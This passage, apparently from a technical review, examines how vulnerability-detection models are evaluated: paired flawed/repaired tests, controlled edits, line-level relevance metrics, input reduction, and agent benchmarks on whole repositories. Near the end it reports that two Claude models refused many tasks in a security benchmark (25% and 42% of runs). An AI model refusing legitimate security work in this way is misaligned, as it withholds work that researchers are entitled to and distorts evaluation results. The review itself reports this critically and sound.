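| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% |

The same six models lost about one point or less when the researchers renamed parameters or functions or deleted comments. By the reasoning in the firmware study, they should depend on structure rather than words. Yet none of the models trained on Devign could distinguish a flawed function from its repaired version. Training on such pairs raised accuracy on them to about 60%, but those models then averaged 56% on Devign, where always answering "sound" gives about 54%.

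Scores far below 50% are strange. A model that overlooked the repair would give both versions the same answer and get exactly one of them right. If $C$ is the share of pairs with both answers right and $R$ the share with both wrong, accuracy on the pairs is

$$C+\tfrac12(1-C-R)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(C-R).$$

CodeBERT's 29.4% therefore means that its reversed pairs outnumbered its correct ones by 41 percentage points. The length shortcut described earlier may explain some of the reversals. The two halves of the dataset might also differ in some other way, since the researchers obtained them differently. But a model trained on the pairs could have learned any strong difference of this kind, and accuracy after such training stayed near 60%.

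More recent studies usually report $C$ itself. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[\hat y_i^{\,\text{flawed}}=1 \text{ and } \hat y_i^{\,\text{repaired}}=0\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\hat y$ is the model's answer. A model that ignored the code and flagged each function at random with probability $p$ would get $p(1-p)$ of the pairs right, which is at most 25%. It would reverse the same share, so comparing correct with reversed pairs shows whether a model responds to repairs at all. GPT-5.2, which flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and judged both correctly in 11%, can have reversed at most 7%. It therefore responds slightly in the right direction. Its F1 on the same functions would be about 67%, the same as for flagging everything. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 was 29 to 59 points higher than the share of correct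 pairs, depending on the model and benchmark.

Most of this work uses pairs from PrimeVul. According to *AEGIS* (2026), PrimeVul's test set has 435 pairs, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. *MiST* (2026) uses these pairs to test language models with additional training on security material. *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compares its system, Phoenix, with two earlier systems.

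| System | Test pairs | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1,000 pairs | 11% |
| Grok 4.3, prompted | 1,000 pairs | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | PrimeVul | 5.2%, or 18.2% with step-by-step reasoning |
| MiST-32B, fine-tuned | PrimeVul | 16.4%, or 21.3% with step-by-step reasoning |
| VulTrial, GPT-4o agents that debate | PrimeVul | 18.6% |
| RASM-Vul, DeepSeek-V3 with a database of past flaws | PrimeVul | 21.4% |
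| Phoenix, small open models | PrimeVul | 64.4% |

Phoenix's result is not comparable with the others because Phoenix uses the repair, which nobody has when looking for an unknown flaw. One agent receives the flawed function, the repaired function, the public description of the flaw and the programmer's commit message, and cuts the code down to the relevant part. A second agent uses the same material to write a behavioural contract that the repaired version should meet and the flawed version should break, so the contract spells out what the repair added. A third agent checks each version against this contract. Even with this help, Phoenix got more than a third of the pairs wrong.

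Training on pairs doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *PatchCon* (2026) presents a detector trained to separate flawed functions from their repairs, but most of the time when it fails, it still gives both versions the same label. The detector reversed 12% of the pairs, labelling the flawed function safe and the repair flawed. This was more than any model it was compared with, partly because models that flag almost every function can rarely reverse a pair.

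A model can pass a paired test without understanding the code, by learning to recognise the kind of code that repairs add, as the linear probes described earlier did. A model that does understand the code can also fail, because some labels are wrong. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions that Devign labels as flawed, they found a flaw in 68, none in 23, and could not decide on 9. If neither version in a pair has a flaw, a perfect detector would mark both as sound, and the test would count that as an error. The repaired version can also contain a different flaw. Wang and Huang found the same function from the mruby project twice in PrimeVul, once labelled sound because it fixes one known flaw and once labelled flawed because it still contains another. They also judged that 17 of Phoenix's 97 false alarms pointed to real security problems in repaired code.

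### Edits that keep or remove the flaw

Real repairs vary in size and often include unrelated changes. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, control the edits more tightly. Their tool, VIPer, looks for ten kinds of flaw in synthetic SARD programs by applying rules to a program graph. For one kind of buffer overflow, the rule is that a call writes $n$ bytes into a buffer of length $L$ with $L<n$. VIPer then makes two sorts of edit:

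- Edits that keep the flaw reduce $L$ by one or increase $n$ by one.
- Edits that remove the flaw set $L$ to $n$ or $n$ to $L$.

Both sorts change the same numbers, so a detector can't pass just by reacting whenever those numbers change. Replacing `64` with `48` in `save_name` serves as the same control.

The researchers trained five detectors on SARD, and the table shows three of them. The first figure in each cell is how often the verdict stayed the same after an edit that kept the flaw, and the second is how often it changed after an edit that removed the flaw. Both should be 100%.

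| Flaw | LineVul | SySeVR | DeepWukong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly calculated buffer size | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99% / 32% |
| Length one too large | 100% / 0% | 97% / 21% | 100% / 5% |
| Memory used after release | 100% / 0% | 94% / 44% | 100% / 1% |
| Memory released twice | 100% / 0% | 64% / 92% | 100% / 0% |
| Write before the start of a buffer | 100% / 0% | 94% / 9% | 91% / 35% |

Averaged over the five detectors, only about 2% of the edits that kept the flaw changed the verdict, but about 84% of the edits that removed it left the "vulnerable" verdict in place. LineVul's verdict never changed after either kind of edit. SySeVR and DeepWukong replace the names programmers chose with placeholders, yet this normalisation did not make them reliably drop the "vulnerable" verdict once the flaw was gone. SySeVR seems to do well on double frees (memory released twice), but it also dropped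 the "vulnerable" verdict after 36% of the edits that left that flaw in place.

Das and colleagues also combine the two rates into one "satisfaction rate", the share of all edits that get the desired response. For flaws involving unchecked array indexes, LineVul scores about 86% without ever changing its verdict, because VIPer produced many more edits that keep the flaw than edits that remove it. A model that always gives the same answer can therefore score well on this measure, much as it can on accuracy when flaws are rare.

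VIPer also exposed a shortcut that renaming does not remove. Repairs in SARD often put code behind a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`, and the researchers found this pattern in 326 files. When they added `if(0==1) return;` to the start of each function, the share of flaws detected fell by 29 percentage points for DeepWukong and 21 for ReVeal, another graph-based detector. Both had apparently learned to associate impossible conditions with code that has no flaw.

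The main weakness of the study is that SARD is synthetic. A detector trained on real projects might respond differently to these edits, and the rules cover only flaws simple enough to describe in a graph. Normalisation can also remove the difference being tested, since a pipeline that replaces every number makes `save_name` and its repair identical. Researchers should therefore check that the normalised texts still differ before attributing a failure to the model.

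### Lines and tokens behind a verdict

Another approach is to ask which part of a function led to the verdict. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, propose a measure called Detection Alignment (DA). An explanation method gives each token a relevance score. The researchers add up the scores on each line and rescale the sums to values $r_l$ between 0 and 1. With $g_l=1$ for a flawed line and 0 for any other, the alignment for one function is

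$$\mathrm{DA}=\frac{\sum_l \min(r_l,g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l,g_l)}.$$

The metric is 1 if all the relevance falls on the flawed lines and they all have the highest score. A flawed function that the detector misses gets 0.

Pintore and colleagues used four methods of computing relevance to test fine-tuned detectors on BigVul. LineVul had an F1 of 0.91 but an alignment of only 0.085 to 0.121, depending on the method. CodeT5 had an F1 of 0.93 and an alignment of 0.078 to 0.122. In one function, the flaw was a call to `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking its length, but a CodeBERT model trained on Devign gave more relevance to a nearby `memcpy`. `memcpy` occurs in 766 of Devign's flawed functions and `strcpy` in only 36, so the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with flaws.

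Alignment tends to fall as functions get longer, so the low alignment may be less serious than it looks next to an F1 above 0.9. Suppose one line is flawed and has a relevance of 1, and every other line has 0.2. The alignment is 0.33 in a function of 11 lines and 0.05 in one of 101 lines, although the flawed line is five times as relevant as any other line in both. Random relevance scores between 0 and 1 would give about 0.08 in the shorter function. The paper reports no such baseline, so it's unclear how far LineVul's results are from chance. The earlier comparison of LineVul's top-ranked lines with a random order is easier to interpret.

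The line labels can also penalise a detector for using relevant lines. In `save_name`, the repair changes the line with the check, but the overflow happens at `memcpy` and depends on the array declaration, so a detector that used all three lines would lose points for two of them. The models also read at most 510 tokens, and 426 of the 1,055 flawed test functions are longer, so the flawed line may be missing from the input. Even high alignment would not show that a model had learned semantics, because a rule that flags every `memcpy` would point to the right line whenever `memcpy` is the flaw.

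Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, use input reduction, which does not rely on relevance scores. They cut a program down for as long as the model gives the same prediction. Their tool, SIVAND, splits the input into parts and tests the model on each part alone, then on the input with each part removed. It keeps any smaller version that leaves the prediction unchanged. If there is none, it splits the input into smaller parts. It stops when removing any single remaining part would change the prediction.

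They applied it to models that name Java methods or find wrongly used variables, and could often remove 90% or more of the input. One method sets up a screen in an Android app, and a network called code2vec correctly named it `onCreate`. The prediction survived until only this was left:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

To predict the method's name, the network needed only the call to a method of the same name, not the rest of what the method does. That call is good evidence because methods like this one usually call the version they override.

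Rabin and colleagues did not study flaw detection, but their method would apply to it. If a detector still flagged `save_name` when only `memcpy(name, input, len);` remained, it could not be comparing the limit with the array size. Reducing normalised functions would also be a quick way to look for cues that normalisation left behind. But the method finds only one set of tokens that is enough for the verdict, and the model may use others on the full function. The reduced text may also be unlike any code the model was trained on, so the model's answer may reveal little. "Sound" verdicts are hard to study this way because an empty function is sound.

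### When one function is not enough

All of these tests assume that the correct answer can be found in the function. Risse and colleagues checked this on the 151 functions in which they had confirmed a flaw, and concluded that identifying the flaw always required information from outside the function. Depending on the dataset, the missing information was what another function does in 43% to 52% of cases, and which arguments a caller can pass in 40% to 47%. The rest depended on global variables, type definitions or the system on which the program runs. One TensorFlow Lite function, for example, divides by its parameter `num_splits` and crashes if that is zero, but its code doesn't show whether any caller can pass zero.

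They then took 90 functions labelled as sound and tried to imagine a reasonable program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. The label thus depends on the function $x$ and on its context $k$, the rest of the program. The best estimate from the text alone is an average over the contexts in which that text might occur:

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,g(x,k).$$

Cleaning the input can't show the model which context is the real one. It can even make the problem worse by removing names that hint at the context. For example, renaming a parameter from `untrusted_len` to `VAR2` removes a hint that an attacker can choose its value.

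A model could legitimately learn that a missing check makes a flaw more likely, even when it doesn't prove one. Risse and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores of function-level detectors. Their finding still changes how to read paired tests. A prompted model may flag both versions of a function because some caller could cause trouble in either, which is often true. GPT-5.2's 82% may therefore reflect an ill-posed question as well as poor discrimination. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reduces this problem by selecting PrimeVul pairs with flaws, such as out-of-bounds access, that can be assessed from evidence inside one function, and with versions of at most 150 lines.

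### Whole repositories and running programs

Giving the model the rest of the program is the more direct solution. *VulnGym* (2026) asks coding agents, which are language models that can search and read files, to explore a whole repository and trace a path from where outside data enters to the unsafe operation. It criticises earlier tests that also supplied surrounding code but named the function to judge, so the agent did not have to find it. Its annotations of the evidence for each flaw show where an agent's search went wrong.

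A repository can also offer shortcuts, because its history may contain the fix. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) runs a paired test on 265 cases with agents that include Claude Opus 5.5 and several GPT models. Each agent gets a snapshot without its Git history and can read files, search and run commands, but has no web access. The agents therefore can't look up the fix, though they could still remember it from training. Opus 5.5 also judges the agents' reports, including its own, and could favour reports whose reasoning resembles its own.

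*MobileCybench* (2026) counts an agent's finding about an Android app only if an executable probe triggers the flaw, which removes the need for a judge. A detector that relied only on a project's naming style or the length of its functions would score nothing. The benchmark also comes close to testing normalisation, because some runs give the agent only the obfuscated app, in which most of the programmer's names are typically gone, while others also include the source code.

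| Agent's model | Flaws triggered, obfuscated app only | Flaws triggered, source visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 24% |
| All five | 28.8% | 32.8% |

The agents did nearly as well without the source code. This is much stronger evidence that they reason about behaviour than a score that holds up after renaming, because the agents had to trigger the flaw. The numbers are small, though, since the percentages fit a set of 25 flaws, which would make the overall gap five successes out of 125. The two Claude models also refused many tasks (25% of runs for Opus 4.8 and 42% for Opus 5), so their rates probably understate what they can do.

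A failed probe doesn't prove that code is sound, so execution alone tests whether an agent can find flaws but not whether it correctly identifies safe code. Running the same probe on the repaired program would partly address this. If the probe works before the repair and fails after it, the agent has found the behaviour that the repair changed, regardless of the names, comments or layout in either version.
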